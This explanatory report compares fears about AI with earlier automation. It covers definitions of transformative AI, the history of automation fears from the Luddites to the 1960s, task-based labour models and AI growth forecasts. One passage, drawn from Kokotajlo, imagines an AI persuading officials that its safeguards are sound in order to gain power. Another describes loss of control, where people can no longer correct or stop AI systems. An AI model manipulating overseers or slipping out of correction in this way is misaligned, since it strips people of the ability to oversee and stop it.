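# Marginal and transformative effects of technology: whether AI worries differ in kind from earlier fears about automation and inequality

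## What separates a marginal effect of technology from a transformative one?

People have long feared what new technologies might do to jobs, wages and the distribution of wealth, and artificial intelligence (AI) is the latest example. Some economists and some AI safety researchers (who study how to keep advanced AI from doing serious harm) think AI could go further than any earlier machine by changing how fast the whole economy grows, ending the need for human work, or taking control away from humans. Others expect a large but ordinary technology that spreads slowly. The two groups often argue about different things, partly because people use "transformative" for anything from a better call centre to the end of paid work.

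When a firm buys software to match invoices to payments, the clerk who did that work may lose the job and later find another at lower pay. This may be a disaster for the clerk, but the effect on society is marginal. Most adults nearby still work for a living, and the economy grows at about its old rate. The government can tax some of the gain to pay for retraining, and the firm can uninstall the software if it makes too many mistakes. The effect would be transformative if machines did everything that anyone would pay a person to do, or if they ran the banks, the power grid and the army and nobody could switch them off. Retraining would not help in the first case because no one's work would be needed, and in the second the state might no longer be able to enforce a tax.

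### Marginal and transformative

A marginal effect changes jobs, wages or output without changing the economy's growth regime, the need for human work, or human control. It can still be large enough to ruin a town.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes the "growth regime" by two regularities that the economist Nicholas Kaldor identified in 1957. Output per person grows at a roughly constant rate over the long run, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to owners of capital, also stays roughly constant. In the United States, growth has held at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years, according to *AI and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). Electric power, the car and the computer all arrived during that period. Changes like the clerk's fit within this regime, as does the "modest" scenario in a 2026 economic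 model from the AI company Anthropic.

The standard definition of the other kind of change comes from Holden Karnofsky, then at the grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy. Transformative AI, wrote Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or a larger one. Since that leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed version, under which AI qualifies if it meets any one of these conditions:

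- It can do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing some other technology that then drives such a transition.
- It can perform, unaided and at roughly the cost of a human worker, the tasks that in 2016 made up most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages.
- It is itself the main driver of the transition, as very advanced surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

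In a later note for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser reported that most people who encountered the definition took it to mean something milder than intended, perhaps because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" is common and usually refers to a much smaller change. To show the intended scale, Muehlhauser charted six measures of human well-being and power over recorded history, including life expectancy, income per person, energy use and the capacity to make war. The change that followed the first industrial revolution is far larger than any other on the chart, including those associated with the Black Death, both world wars and the later "industrial revolutions".

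Transformative AI differs from artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, two terms often used in its place. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all such work. Both terms describe what a system can do, whereas "transformative" describes its effect on the world, a distinction the Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry draws. An AI that excelled at a few branches of science but was poor at everything else could be transformative without being general. An AI could also be general without being transformative. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites work that classes today's models as AGI on a looser definition, yet calls AI's economic effects disappointing so far outside a few applications, such as coding.

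Karnofsky's detailed definition somewhat blurs the line between what AI can do and the effects it has. Its condition about jobs and wages concerns capability, so an AI system could meet that condition in a laboratory years before firms use the system. Under his short definition, a transition is transformative only once its effects occur. Economists call the spread of a technology into actual use diffusion, and much of the disagreement about AI is over how long diffusion takes.

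Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone tried to sort out the vocabulary by grading it. In Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2022), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, there are three levels:

| Level | What changes | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Narrowly transformative | One domain, such as warfare or education | Nuclear weapons |
| Transformative | Most important aspects of life and society | Electricity, the internal combustion engine |
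| Radically transformative | The measures of human progress themselves | The agricultural and industrial revolutions |

The middle level includes what economists call general-purpose technologies, which most of the economy uses and which prompt further inventions, as steam, electricity and computing did. Karnofsky's definition corresponds only to the radical level. Two people may therefore both call AI "transformative" when one is comparing it to electricity and the other to the industrial revolution, which is a level higher. Electricity had enormous effects but does not meet the stricter definition, because it did not change the measures of progress as drastically as the industrial revolution had.

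Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone define all three levels as involving practically irreversible change, which no group could undo, however motivated, knowledgeable or well resourced. For example, nobody could now abolish electricity without a catastrophic loss of life, or return great-power politics to its state before the atomic bomb.

### Level effects and growth effects

A technology can make an economy richer through a level effect or a growth effect. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate.

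Suppose a new technology adds 10 percent to output, spread over ten years, in an economy that otherwise grows at 2 percent. Growth runs at about 3 percent for that decade and then drops back. After fifty years, output is 10 percent higher than it would have been without the technology. If growth had instead risen permanently from 2 to 3 percent, output would be about 63 percent higher. Both cases produce about the same growth figures for the first ten years, so a few years of strong productivity growth would not be enough to establish AI's long-run effect.

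Doubling times make growth rates easier to grasp. At a constant annual rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years, which gives the following:

| Annual growth | Years for output to double | Output after 35 years, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 | 2 |
| 4 percent | 18 | 4 |
| 15 percent | 5 | about 130 |
| 30 percent | under 3 | about 9,700 |

Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, defined "explosive growth" as growth in total world output of more than 30 percent a year, the threshold in the bottom row. Nothing in the historical record comes near that rate. World output has grown by about 3 percent a year since 1900, and that includes the effect of a growing population. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* points out that trend growth per person in the world's leading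 economy has never passed 3 percent a year, through steam, electricity, modern medicine and the internet.

Some economists set a much lower bar than explosive growth, based on total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technical progress. TFP is the output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. According to RAND, a US research organisation, statisticians calculate its growth by taking growth in output per hour and subtracting the parts due to better-qualified workers and more capital per worker. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025) defines transformative AI as AI that raises TFP growth to at least 3 to 5 times its historical rate, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) reports. If TFP had been growing at 1 percent a year, that would mean 3 to 5 percent. Such an economy would be unprecedented at the technological frontier,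 but it would still take well over a decade to double.

A TFP threshold can be checked, but it can miss transformative changes. An AI surveillance system that kept a dictatorship in power for centuries would meet Karnofsky's third condition, yet might never show up in productivity.

### Four tests

A change can differ in kind from the clerk's case in how large and fast it is, how many kinds of work it affects, whether anyone can reverse it, and whether people stay in control.

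Size and speed belong together because the same change can be manageable over a century and ruinous over ten years. Asterisk's *The Great Inflection*, a published debate about explosive growth, has a useful comparison: a decade at 20 percent growth amounts to about 90 years at 2 percent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) makes the parallel forecast for technology, that AI could drive a century's worth of progress in less than ten years. Laws, schools and pension systems would have to absorb in one political generation what earlier societies absorbed in four. (That worry also runs through the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a statement that sixteen Nobel laureates joined.)

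The range of work a technology can do matters because people who lose jobs to automation usually need to find other work. A clerk can become a carer or a bus driver as long as machines can't do those jobs more cheaply. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek argue that transformative AI would be new because it would replicate and exceed human thought, which people still had to offer when earlier technologies strengthened human muscles or processed information faster.

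Growiec and colleagues make the same point with a model in which production needs physical capital and cognitive work, and the cognitive work comes from people, AI or both. While AI is only a tool, it and human work are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. As AI grows abundant, human work stays scarce and limits output, so labour keeps a solid share of income however good the tools become. They call this scenario non-transformative, even though AI raises output in it. Once AI can perform every essential task alone, human work becomes replaceable and its share of income falls. In a period between these two stages, some essential tasks still require a person. By this standard, AI becomes transformative only when it can perform the last essential task, which is a much stricter test than Karnofsky's half of world wages. An economy that had automated 90 percent of its essential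 tasks would still need people, but it would pass Karnofsky's test if those tasks had earned most of the wages.

Being hard to reverse does less to separate transformative technologies from marginal ones than one might expect, because the QWERTY keyboard meets that test as well as electricity does. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone offer the keyboard as an example of lock-in, a design so widespread that changing course has become extremely difficult. The test matters because of timing. Muehlhauser suggests that the industrial revolution's eventual effects may have been more or less guaranteed by 1810, when most of them had yet to happen. If AI follows that pattern, people may lose the chance to choose a different course before the consequences are clear.

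One test of whether a technology is transformative is whether people can keep control of it, a question that earlier fears about machines hardly touched. Mill owners, unions and parliaments fought over who would gain from the power loom, but nobody expected the looms to make decisions. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against their wishes. At the extreme, it is an existential risk, meaning that it could lead to human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A society that cannot do without electricity can still regulate it, re-route it and shut down a dangerous plant, but a society that had lost control of its AI could not make that kind of correction.

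Ordinary economic accounts do not show the difference between a marginal effect and a transformative one. In the model of Growiec and colleagues, income that goes to autonomous AI has exactly the same effect on inequality within a country as income that goes to foreign owners, because either way it leaves the domestic population. This is right as far as inequality is concerned. But people can negotiate with foreign owners, tax them or expropriate them, and they may not be able to do the same with autonomous AI. An economist with only the income figures could not tell which situation the country was in.

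### Why one test does not settle the others

Growth could accelerate dramatically while people remain in control. Growiec and colleagues assume this when they discuss "human-aligned" transformative AI, meaning AI that acts in line with human wishes. In their scenario, the economy probably grows faster, but nearly all income ends up going to the owners of computers and robots. This raises the same concern about distribution as earlier technologies did, on a larger scale.

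In theory, fast growth need not push workers' share of income to zero. Trammell and Korinek describe an economy in which machines build more machines without human help, but consumer goods are still made by machines and labour together, with each earning a fixed share of the proceeds. Consumption then grows rapidly without reducing labour's share in that sector. They treat this as a special case that depends on one exact form of the production function, and they set it aside, but it shows that speed and breadth are separate properties.

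The opposite combination, catastrophe with modest growth, is easier to imagine. Jones argues that total output is held back by weak links, essential tasks that are hard to automate, however cheap everything else becomes. Growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks. But breaking a single link can be enough to cause serious damage. Someone with an AI that was superhuman only at software could attack the financial system or a virology laboratory in a year when the economy grew by an ordinary 2 percent.

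In *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Daniel Kokotajlo applies similar reasoning to control. Before AI can speed up the world economy, it has to become cheaper than human workers, and firms have to design new products, build factories and displace established competitors. Gaining political power may take much less. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought. It is far too expensive to replace office workers but shrewd enough to persuade officials that its safeguards are sound. The "point of no return", after which people have lost most of their ability to reduce the danger, could come years before growth picks up.

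Kokotajlo's historical parallel is the European empires. By 1700 they ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, but world output was still on roughly the path it had followed since antiquity. Growth took off only around 1850. Kokotajlo admits that the parallel is loose, and in that case people lost control to other people rather than to AI. Kokotajlo also allows that growth could instead speed up well before any point of no return. Still, the conquered peoples would have learned very little about their situation from the growth rate of the world economy.

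## What happened when earlier machines took over human work?

People have warned for about 250 years that machines would leave workers with nothing to do. So far they have been wrong about work as a whole, though often right about particular workers. *The Work of the Future*, a report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), shows that the share of American adults in paid employment rose for most of the past 125 years (Autor, Mindell and Reynolds, 2020). In the same period whole trades disappeared, and many of the people in them ended up in worse jobs or none. Whether this record is reassuring about AI depends on why work survived.

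### The fears, from 1811 to 1966

Between 1811 and 1816, English textile workers known as Luddites broke into workshops and smashed machines. Their motives were mixed, according to *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015), though their name now stands for hatred of technology. In Nottingham, the workers cared more about low pay and working practices than about mechanisation itself. In Lancashire, the machines were a convenient target in a quarrel with employers. Only the wool-croppers of Yorkshire, who finished cloth by hand, clearly set out to slow mechanisation.

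The handloom weavers, who worked at home or in small workshops, had good reason to fear the machines. After 1815 the factories destroyed their trade quite quickly, and the real incomes of most home workers fell while factory wages rose. Mokyr and colleagues describe the change as largely confined to one generation. Most weavers could not take jobs in cotton mills or train as engineers or telegraph operators, but their children could.

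David Ricardo, one of the leading economists of the time, had believed that labour-saving machinery was good for everyone, apart from some inconvenience while workers changed jobs. He withdrew that opinion in 1821 in "On Machinery", a chapter he added to the third edition of his main work, *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In it he imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays wages. Each year the workers produce £15,000 worth of food and other necessities, which replaces the £13,000 and leaves a profit of £2,000. One year the capitalist has half of them build a machine instead. At the end of the year he has a machine worth £7,500 and only £7,500 worth of necessities. He takes his usual £2,000 profit, which leaves £5,500 for next year's wages. He is no poorer than before, because the machine makes up the difference, but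 he can now employ fewer than half as many people.

Ricardo concluded that the workers' hostility to machinery was "not founded on prejudice and error". His example depends on the theory that wages come out of a limited fund, so that spending on a machine leaves less for workers. Other economists soon narrowed his conclusion. Nassau Senior, in *Three Lectures on the Rate of Wages* (1830), allowed that machinery could lower general wages only when building it took labour away from making goods for workers, or when the machine itself used up more of those goods than it produced.

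Ricardo did not want to discourage machinery either. He thought that inventions arrived gradually, that owners would save part of their higher profits and hire people with the savings, and that a country which refused machines would drive its capital abroad. Investment at home would always create some demand for labour because, he wrote, "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men", which nobody had reason to question in 1821.

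In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes used the term "technological unemployment" for what happens when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might, within his lifetime, need only a quarter of the human effort they then took, but he called the problem a "temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that in a hundred years people in the more advanced countries would be four to eight times better off. They might work fifteen hours a week, and their difficulty would be how to fill their free time.

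This was a reasonable guess from the trend. The working week in US manufacturing had shrunk from 59.6 hours in 1900 to 50.6 in 1930, and Mokyr and colleagues calculate that at the same pace it would have reached about 25 hours by 2015. Hours kept falling, but not that far. In the industrial West, the average worker worked about 2,950 hours in 1870 and 1,500 in 1998. So people took part of the gains from machines as free time and part as goods, which still required workers to make them.

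Mokyr and colleagues also note that fears about technology often appear when growth is weak. During the Depression, the US labour economist Ewan Clague wrote that machines were displacing workers faster than the economy could reabsorb them, and that age and death would eventually remove the surplus of older workers. This pattern is a reason to be somewhat suspicious of such fears, because a slump puts people out of work with or without new machines, and people can easily blame the machines.

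Sixty years before the current claims about AI, some writers were already arguing that automation had become different in kind from earlier technology. The chemist Linus Pauling and 34 co-authors, who called themselves the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), announced that a new era of production had begun. They said that "cybernation", their word for computers joined to self-regulating machines, would bring almost unlimited output while needing less and less human labour. The economist Robert Theobald (1964), in *Cybernation and Human Rights*, called the change "something completely new" and denied that it continued the trend of the previous 150 years.

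The committee noted that output per hour had grown by more than 3.5 percent a year from 1961 to 1963, and that unemployment had stayed at or above 5.5 percent. By its count, private industry had created through its own efforts only about 200,000 of the 4.3 million jobs added between 1957 and 1962. The committee argued that if jobs could no longer distribute income, something else had to, and it called for every family to have a right to an adequate income.

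In the same year Congress set up the National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress, whose members were union leaders, business executives and academics, including the growth economist Robert Solow. In *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), the commission agreed that output per hour was rising faster, at 3.2 percent a year since 1947 against 2 percent in the 35 years before the end of the Second World War. But it rejected the view that paid work was becoming obsolete, and blamed unemployment on weak demand. Total spending has to grow fast enough to match the growth in both output per worker and the number of people looking for work, and in the late 1950s it did not. The commission estimated that 0.4 percentage points of extra growth a year would have stopped unemployment from rising.

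The growth of the early 1960s was a fair test of this diagnosis. The economy grew by more than 4.5 percent a year after 1960, helped by tax cuts, and unemployment had fallen from 5.6 to 4.1 percent by the end of 1965. If machines had made those workers useless, extra spending would not have put them back to work. The commission concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". Its conclusion covered only the next ten years, the period Congress had asked about, and the members admitted that they could not tell whether the computer was more revolutionary than electric power. They also recommended a minimum income for families and government jobs for people nobody else would hire, so they were closer to the Triple Revolution committee on policy than on diagnosis.

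Nearly all these fears were about people who would lose out in a society that still needed workers. The 1964 committee was the exception, because its members thought that need was ending. But even they assumed that people would keep running the machines and that a government could distribute what the machines made.

### Why people still had work

Mokyr and colleagues explain why the Luddites' worst fears did not come true. The machines of the early nineteenth century could do only a limited number of the tasks people did, and they raised the demand for people to do the rest, such as mechanics, supervisors and accountants. Inventors also came up with new products that led to whole new industries, which the economists of the time almost entirely failed to foresee.

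Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, turn this explanation into a task-based model, in which producing anything takes many tasks and either people or machines do each one. Making a shirt, for example, involves design, spinning, weaving, dyeing, accounting and sales. In the model, technology changes the demand for labour through these effects:

- **Displacement effect:** machines take over tasks that people used to do, which lowers the labour share.
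- **Productivity effect:** production gets cheaper and output grows, which raises the demand for people in the tasks that machines have not taken over.
- **Reinstatement effect:** new tasks appear in which people have an advantage over machines, which raises the labour share.

The algebra is short in the simplest case. Put all the tasks on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*, ordered so that people's advantage over machines grows as the number rises. Machines do every task up to a point *I*, and people do the rest. If each task earns a fixed share of income, then

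labour share = *N* − *I*.

Automation raises *I* and so lowers labour's share, while new tasks raise *N* and so increase that share. Total wages equal output multiplied by labour's share, so automation alone raises total wages only if output grows by proportionately more than the share shrinks.

A mediocre machine can be worse for workers than a highly productive one. Acemoglu and Restrepo call mediocre machines "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an example. A firm that replaces its telephone staff with a recorded menu removes their jobs but saves little money, so the productivity gain is too small to create much work elsewhere. A machine that cuts costs drastically also displaces people, but it leaves customers with more money to spend on other things, which creates work elsewhere.

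As American farmers bought horse-drawn reapers and harvesters, labour's share of the value of farm output fell from 33 percent to 17 percent between about 1850 and 1870. Output would have had to almost double in value just to keep total farm wages level. Agriculture was then about a third of the economy, so a loss on that scale could have hurt workers generally.

Instead the total demand for labour rose, for two reasons. First, production and jobs moved from farming into industry, partly because of mechanisation. Industry in 1850 paid workers 47 percent of the value it added, so workers received almost three times as much from a dollar of output in a factory as from one on a mechanised farm. Second, the labour share within industry climbed to 55 percent by 1890, as factories and offices created work for machinists, line workers and clerks. Without this new work, known as the reinstatement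 effect, the farm workers would have competed for a fixed stock of factory jobs.

Reinstatement has since weakened. Acemoglu and Restrepo split the growth in total US wages per person since the Second World War into its sources, in percent a year:

| | 1947–1987 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in total wages per person | 2.5 | 1.33 |
| Productivity effect | 2.4 | 1.54 |
| Displacement effect | −0.48 | −0.70 |
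| Reinstatement effect | +0.47 | +0.35 |

In the first forty years, automation displaced a lot of labour, but new tasks almost exactly made up for it. In the next thirty, automation displaced labour faster and new tasks brought it back more slowly, which together reduced the demand for labour by about 10 percent. Productivity also grew more slowly, and after 2000 total wages per person hardly rose.

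These estimates are indirect. Acemoglu and Restrepo infer displacement when an industry's labour share falls by more than changes in wages and capital costs can explain, and reinstatement when it rises by more. A change in firms' power to set prices or wages could produce the same pattern. They check the results against direct measures and find that industries with more robots or more routine jobs shifted further away from labour. The slowdown is probably real, though its size is less certain.

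### What it cost

The longest documented wait for higher wages came in Britain. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), the economic historian Robert Allen compared estimates of output per worker with an index of real wages. The title refers to Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of the English working class in the 1840s. From 1780 to 1840, output per worker rose by 46 percent and real wages by only 12 percent, while profits grew as a share of national income. Wages caught up with productivity only after the middle of the century, by many estimates a wait longer than an average working life. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of machines, since Britain also fought a long war with France in those years and its population grew fast. Charles Feinstein's figures, which Mokyr and colleagues cite, also show slow growth, with wages rising by less than 30 percent from the 1780s to the mid-1850s.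 Some historians think even that rise came at the expense of longer hours in more dangerous workplaces.

The effects of automation are easier to isolate for telephone operators, because one company automated the job at different times in different cities. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced operators with mechanical switches in more than half of the US telephone network. Operating a switchboard had been among the most common jobs for young American women. In *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024), James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross compared cities before and after the change and followed individual women through the census. Young women who came of age afterwards were as likely to have jobs as earlier ones, since growth in clerical and service work made up for the loss. But women who had been operators were more likely, ten years later, to have a lower-paying occupation or to have stopped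 working.

A whole region can be in the operators' position if it depends on one industry. The 1966 commission reported that employment in US coal mining fell by 46 percent from 1947 to 1954, and cited Appalachia as evidence that the country had failed to cope. Farm machinery pushed many Black workers out of the rural South and into cities just as semi-skilled factory jobs there were becoming scarce.

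Robots did similar local damage. In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared parts of the United States whose industries were adopting robots quickly with parts where robots were rare, from 1990 to 2007. They estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points, or roughly three jobs per robot, and lowered wages by 0.42 percent. Before 1990, the places that later got many robots had followed a similar path to the others, which makes it less likely that they were already in decline. The effect may depend on how scarce workers are. Acemoglu and Restrepo note that automation seems to have done less harm in Germany, Japan and South Korea, where populations are ageing and firms are short of middle-aged production workers.

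Automation also changed who earned what. In *Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in US Wage Inequality* (2022), Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into some 500 groups by characteristics such as education, age and sex, and measured how far each group had specialised in routine tasks in industries that automated quickly. The relative decline in the wages of groups that specialised in such work accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the change in the US wage structure since 1980. This is a large share for a single cause, since trade, weaker unions and the spread of higher education were also changing wages. The finding fits the MIT Task Force on the Work of the Future's conclusion (2019) that four decades of rising productivity had not guaranteed gains for the typical worker.

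New kinds of work kept appearing. Using job titles that the US Census Bureau updates every decade, David Autor, Caroline Chin, Anna Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller found in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60 percent of workers in 2018 had a kind of job that did not exist in 1940. Until 1980, most of the new work was in middle-paid factory and office occupations. Since then, it has been mainly in highly paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. A machinist who lost a job in 1995 was therefore less likely than one in 1955 to find new work at similar pay, because more of the new openings were for workers such as software engineers and home carers.

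### Does the record carry over to AI?

An optimist can point out that every earlier wave of automation raised the same alarm, yet each left most people with work. In 1995, for example, the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader's forecast that within thirty years the world might need as little as 2 percent of its workforce to meet all demand. Thirty years later, nothing like that has happened. The 1964 committee had similarly mistaken a few years of high unemployment and fast productivity growth for the end of an era. A bad job market is therefore not enough evidence that AI is different.

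But people still did most of the thinking after all these machines arrived, and AI may change that. Mokyr and colleagues point out that the machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason, compute, read, hear or make snap decisions. Computers later took over only calculation and some routine office work.

In 2015, Mokyr and colleagues thought AI might acquire such abilities and called it "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different. They still judged permanent mass unemployment highly unlikely, partly because people are bad at imagining future jobs. Nobody in 1820 could have foreseen a cyber security expert, and even the brilliant Ricardo got the demand for labour badly wrong. This is a good reason to expect new kinds of work, but a weaker reason to expect that people will do it.

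Their other argument is comparative advantage, the principle that each party benefits from doing what it is relatively best at, even if another party is better at everything. Machines cannot have a comparative advantage in every task, so most people should still have something useful to do. That is correct, but the principle does not guarantee that this work will pay enough to live on.

The model of Acemoglu and Restrepo shows more exactly when the past stops being a guide. New tasks raise the labour share because the model assumes that people have the advantage in them. This assumption was safe for telegraphy in 1850 and programming in 1960, when no machine could have done the new work. If AI could do each new task almost as soon as it appeared, and more cheaply than a person, automation would keep pace with the creation of new tasks. *I* would rise along with *N*, and the gap between them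 would not recover. The productivity effect would fade too, because it raises demand for labour in tasks that machines have not taken over, and few of those would be left.

Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that their evidence supports neither an imminent end of human work nor the belief that new technology always favours labour. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2014) accepts the commission's slogan about jobs and work as true of the 1960s, but people now dispute whether it will hold in the future. Two centuries of history are strong evidence that automating some tasks does not end work, but they include no machine that could do nearly all tasks, including newly created ones.

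## How much could AI speed up economic growth?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual economic growth over the next decade run from about 0.1 to 30 percentage points, according to *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk, 2026). The smallest effect would be hard to detect in the growth figures, while with the largest, the economy would grow more in one year than it now does in ten. Economists at both ends of the range often use task-based models like the one in the previous section. Their forecasts differ because they disagree about how many tasks AI will take over and how much the tasks left to people will hold back the rest of the economy, and because only some of their models let AI speed up research.

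### The small answer

The best-known low estimate comes from Daron Acemoglu, one of the economists behind the task-based model. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), Acemoglu relied on a standard result called Hulten's theorem. When some activity gets cheaper, productivity in the whole economy rises by roughly the saving on that activity multiplied by its share of the economy. A 10 percent saving on a twentieth of the economy, for example, adds about 0.5 percent. For AI, the sum is

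rise in TFP ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks.

Acemoglu estimated that AI could perform or greatly speed up about 20 percent of tasks, and that within ten years firms would find it worth using for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. In experiments, AI had cut the labour cost of a task by 27 percent on average. Labour is only about 57 percent of total cost, so the overall saving was about 15.4 percent. Multiplying this saving by the 4.6 percent share of tasks implies that after ten years total factor productivity (TFP) would be about 0.7 percent higher than without AI, which adds less than 0.1 percentage points a year to its growth.

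Acemoglu then lowered the estimate to a little over half a percent, because the experiments had mostly tested AI on easy tasks. Shenk explains that an easy task, such as transcribing a recording, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. Diagnosing a cough is hard, because the right answer depends on a great deal of context and the doctor may not learn for some time whether the diagnosis was right. Without a clear measure of success, AI can only imitate what people usually do, so Acemoglu expected it to save less on hard tasks.

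The formula is sound for small changes, but its inputs are getting old. The ratings of which tasks AI could affect date from 2023, around the release of OpenAI's GPT-4. The estimates of cost savings came from trials of ChatGPT for office writing and of an even older assistant for customer-service staff. The 23 percent came from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI that recognises things in images.

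Because the inputs multiply, moderate changes to each make a large difference. Doubling the share of tasks, the share worth automating and the saving per task would make the estimate eight times as large. The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) estimated that 40 percent of labour income is exposed to AI, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used Acemoglu's method in 2024 but questioned several of his empirical choices. They estimated that AI would add 0.7 percentage points to TFP growth every year, according to *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026). Acemoglu expected a total gain of about that size over ten years.

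Mixing up totals and annual rates makes the disagreement look smaller than it is. Shenk compares Acemoglu's 0.71 percent with a scenario by the economist Anton Korinek in which GDP (gross domestic product, the economy's total output) grows by 18 percent a year, and calls the gap 25-fold. But Acemoglu's figure covers ten years, so the annual rates differ by a factor of about 250. No plausible change to the inputs of Acemoglu's formula would close that gap. The formula counts only savings on work people already do, and leaves out new products and faster research.

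### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Anthropic's research institute, puts small and large estimates into a single model of the US economy. It describes three possible paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
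| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain when they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Uses in which AI replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per automated task | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% without AI) | 59% | 56% | 45% |
| Unemployment (3.8% without AI) | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

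The inputs in the first three rows work as they do in Acemoglu's formula. In the substantial scenario, AI affects 30 percent of tasks and people use it 40 percent of the time, so it does or assists with 12 percent of all work. Multiplying by the gain on each use and by labour's 60 percent share of income gives

0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032,

or about 3 percent more TFP. (The 0.45 is the natural logarithm of 1.57, a 57 percent gain.) The same sum for the modest scenario gives 0.7 percent, which is Acemoglu's answer, although the economy reaches it by 2030 instead of after a full decade.

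GDP rises by more than TFP because firms also invest more. When AI takes over a person's task, chips, data centres and other capital do the work instead, so firms buy more capital. In the extreme scenario, the economy has 56 percent more capital in 2030 than it would have without AI.

The scenarios also differ in how badly AI disrupts the job market. In the extreme scenario, AI creates no new tasks for people, and those who lose office jobs find it much harder than usual to move into other occupations. The share of AI uses that replace workers doesn't affect the TFP sum above, but it strongly affects who receives the gains.

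By the paper's cautious measure, AI could affect 14 percent of tasks in mid-2026, and people used it for about a tenth of those, or 1.4 percent of all work. Over three and a half years, that share would have to roughly triple in the modest scenario, grow about ninefold in the substantial one, and grow about twentyfold in the extreme one. Almost all the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027, so AI's weak economic effects up to 2026 are compatible with all of them.

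Even the extreme scenario reaches only 15 percent growth, which is the rate for a single year and half the usual threshold for explosive growth. The model goes no further, largely because it has no robots. It covers only AI's effects on cognitive work, which employs 62 percent of US workers. Korinek and colleagues also acknowledge leaving out catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles and financial crises. They leave out the possibility that people who lose their jobs will spend less and so put others out of work. A scenario with 32 percent more GDP therefore assumes that nothing else goes badly wrong.

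### When machines do the research

In the scenarios, AI's help with research hardly matters by 2030, which surprised the researchers who built them. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of useful ideas ends up only 0.6 percent larger than it would have been without AI. In the model, research gets a fixed share of GDP each year, so an economy that is 5 percent larger has a 5 percent larger research budget. That raises TFP growth from 1 percent a year to 1.05 percent at most.

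Research plays a much larger role in the argument for explosive growth. If a country doubles its factories, machines and workers, it can run a second copy of everything, so output doubles without any new ideas. If it also has better ideas, output more than doubles, since both copies can use them. Ordinarily a country cannot grow this way for long, because it can use extra output to build machines but not to make more people. If AI could do everything workers and researchers do, the country could use extra output to expand both its labor and its research.

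According to Trammell and Korinek, AI that automates production lets capital copy itself, which can raise growth sharply. AI that automates research also lets capital improve itself, so growth can keep accelerating. In 2023, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch AI, reviewed the arguments and found explosive growth plausible if AI could replace human labour across the economy. They thought high confidence was unwarranted, partly because of regulation and physical bottlenecks.

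Whether the loop accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Let *A* be the level of technology and *R* the amount of research input, meaning researchers and their equipment. A common model of research is

growth rate of *A* = *c* × *R*ᵃ ÷ *A*ᵇ,

where *c* is a constant, *a* measures how much extra research effort helps, and *b* measures how much harder each further improvement becomes. If research input doubles and stays at the new level, technology grows faster for a while. Then the greater difficulty cancels out the greater effort, and growth returns to its old rate. By that time technology has gained an extra *r* doublings, where *r* = *a*/*b*.

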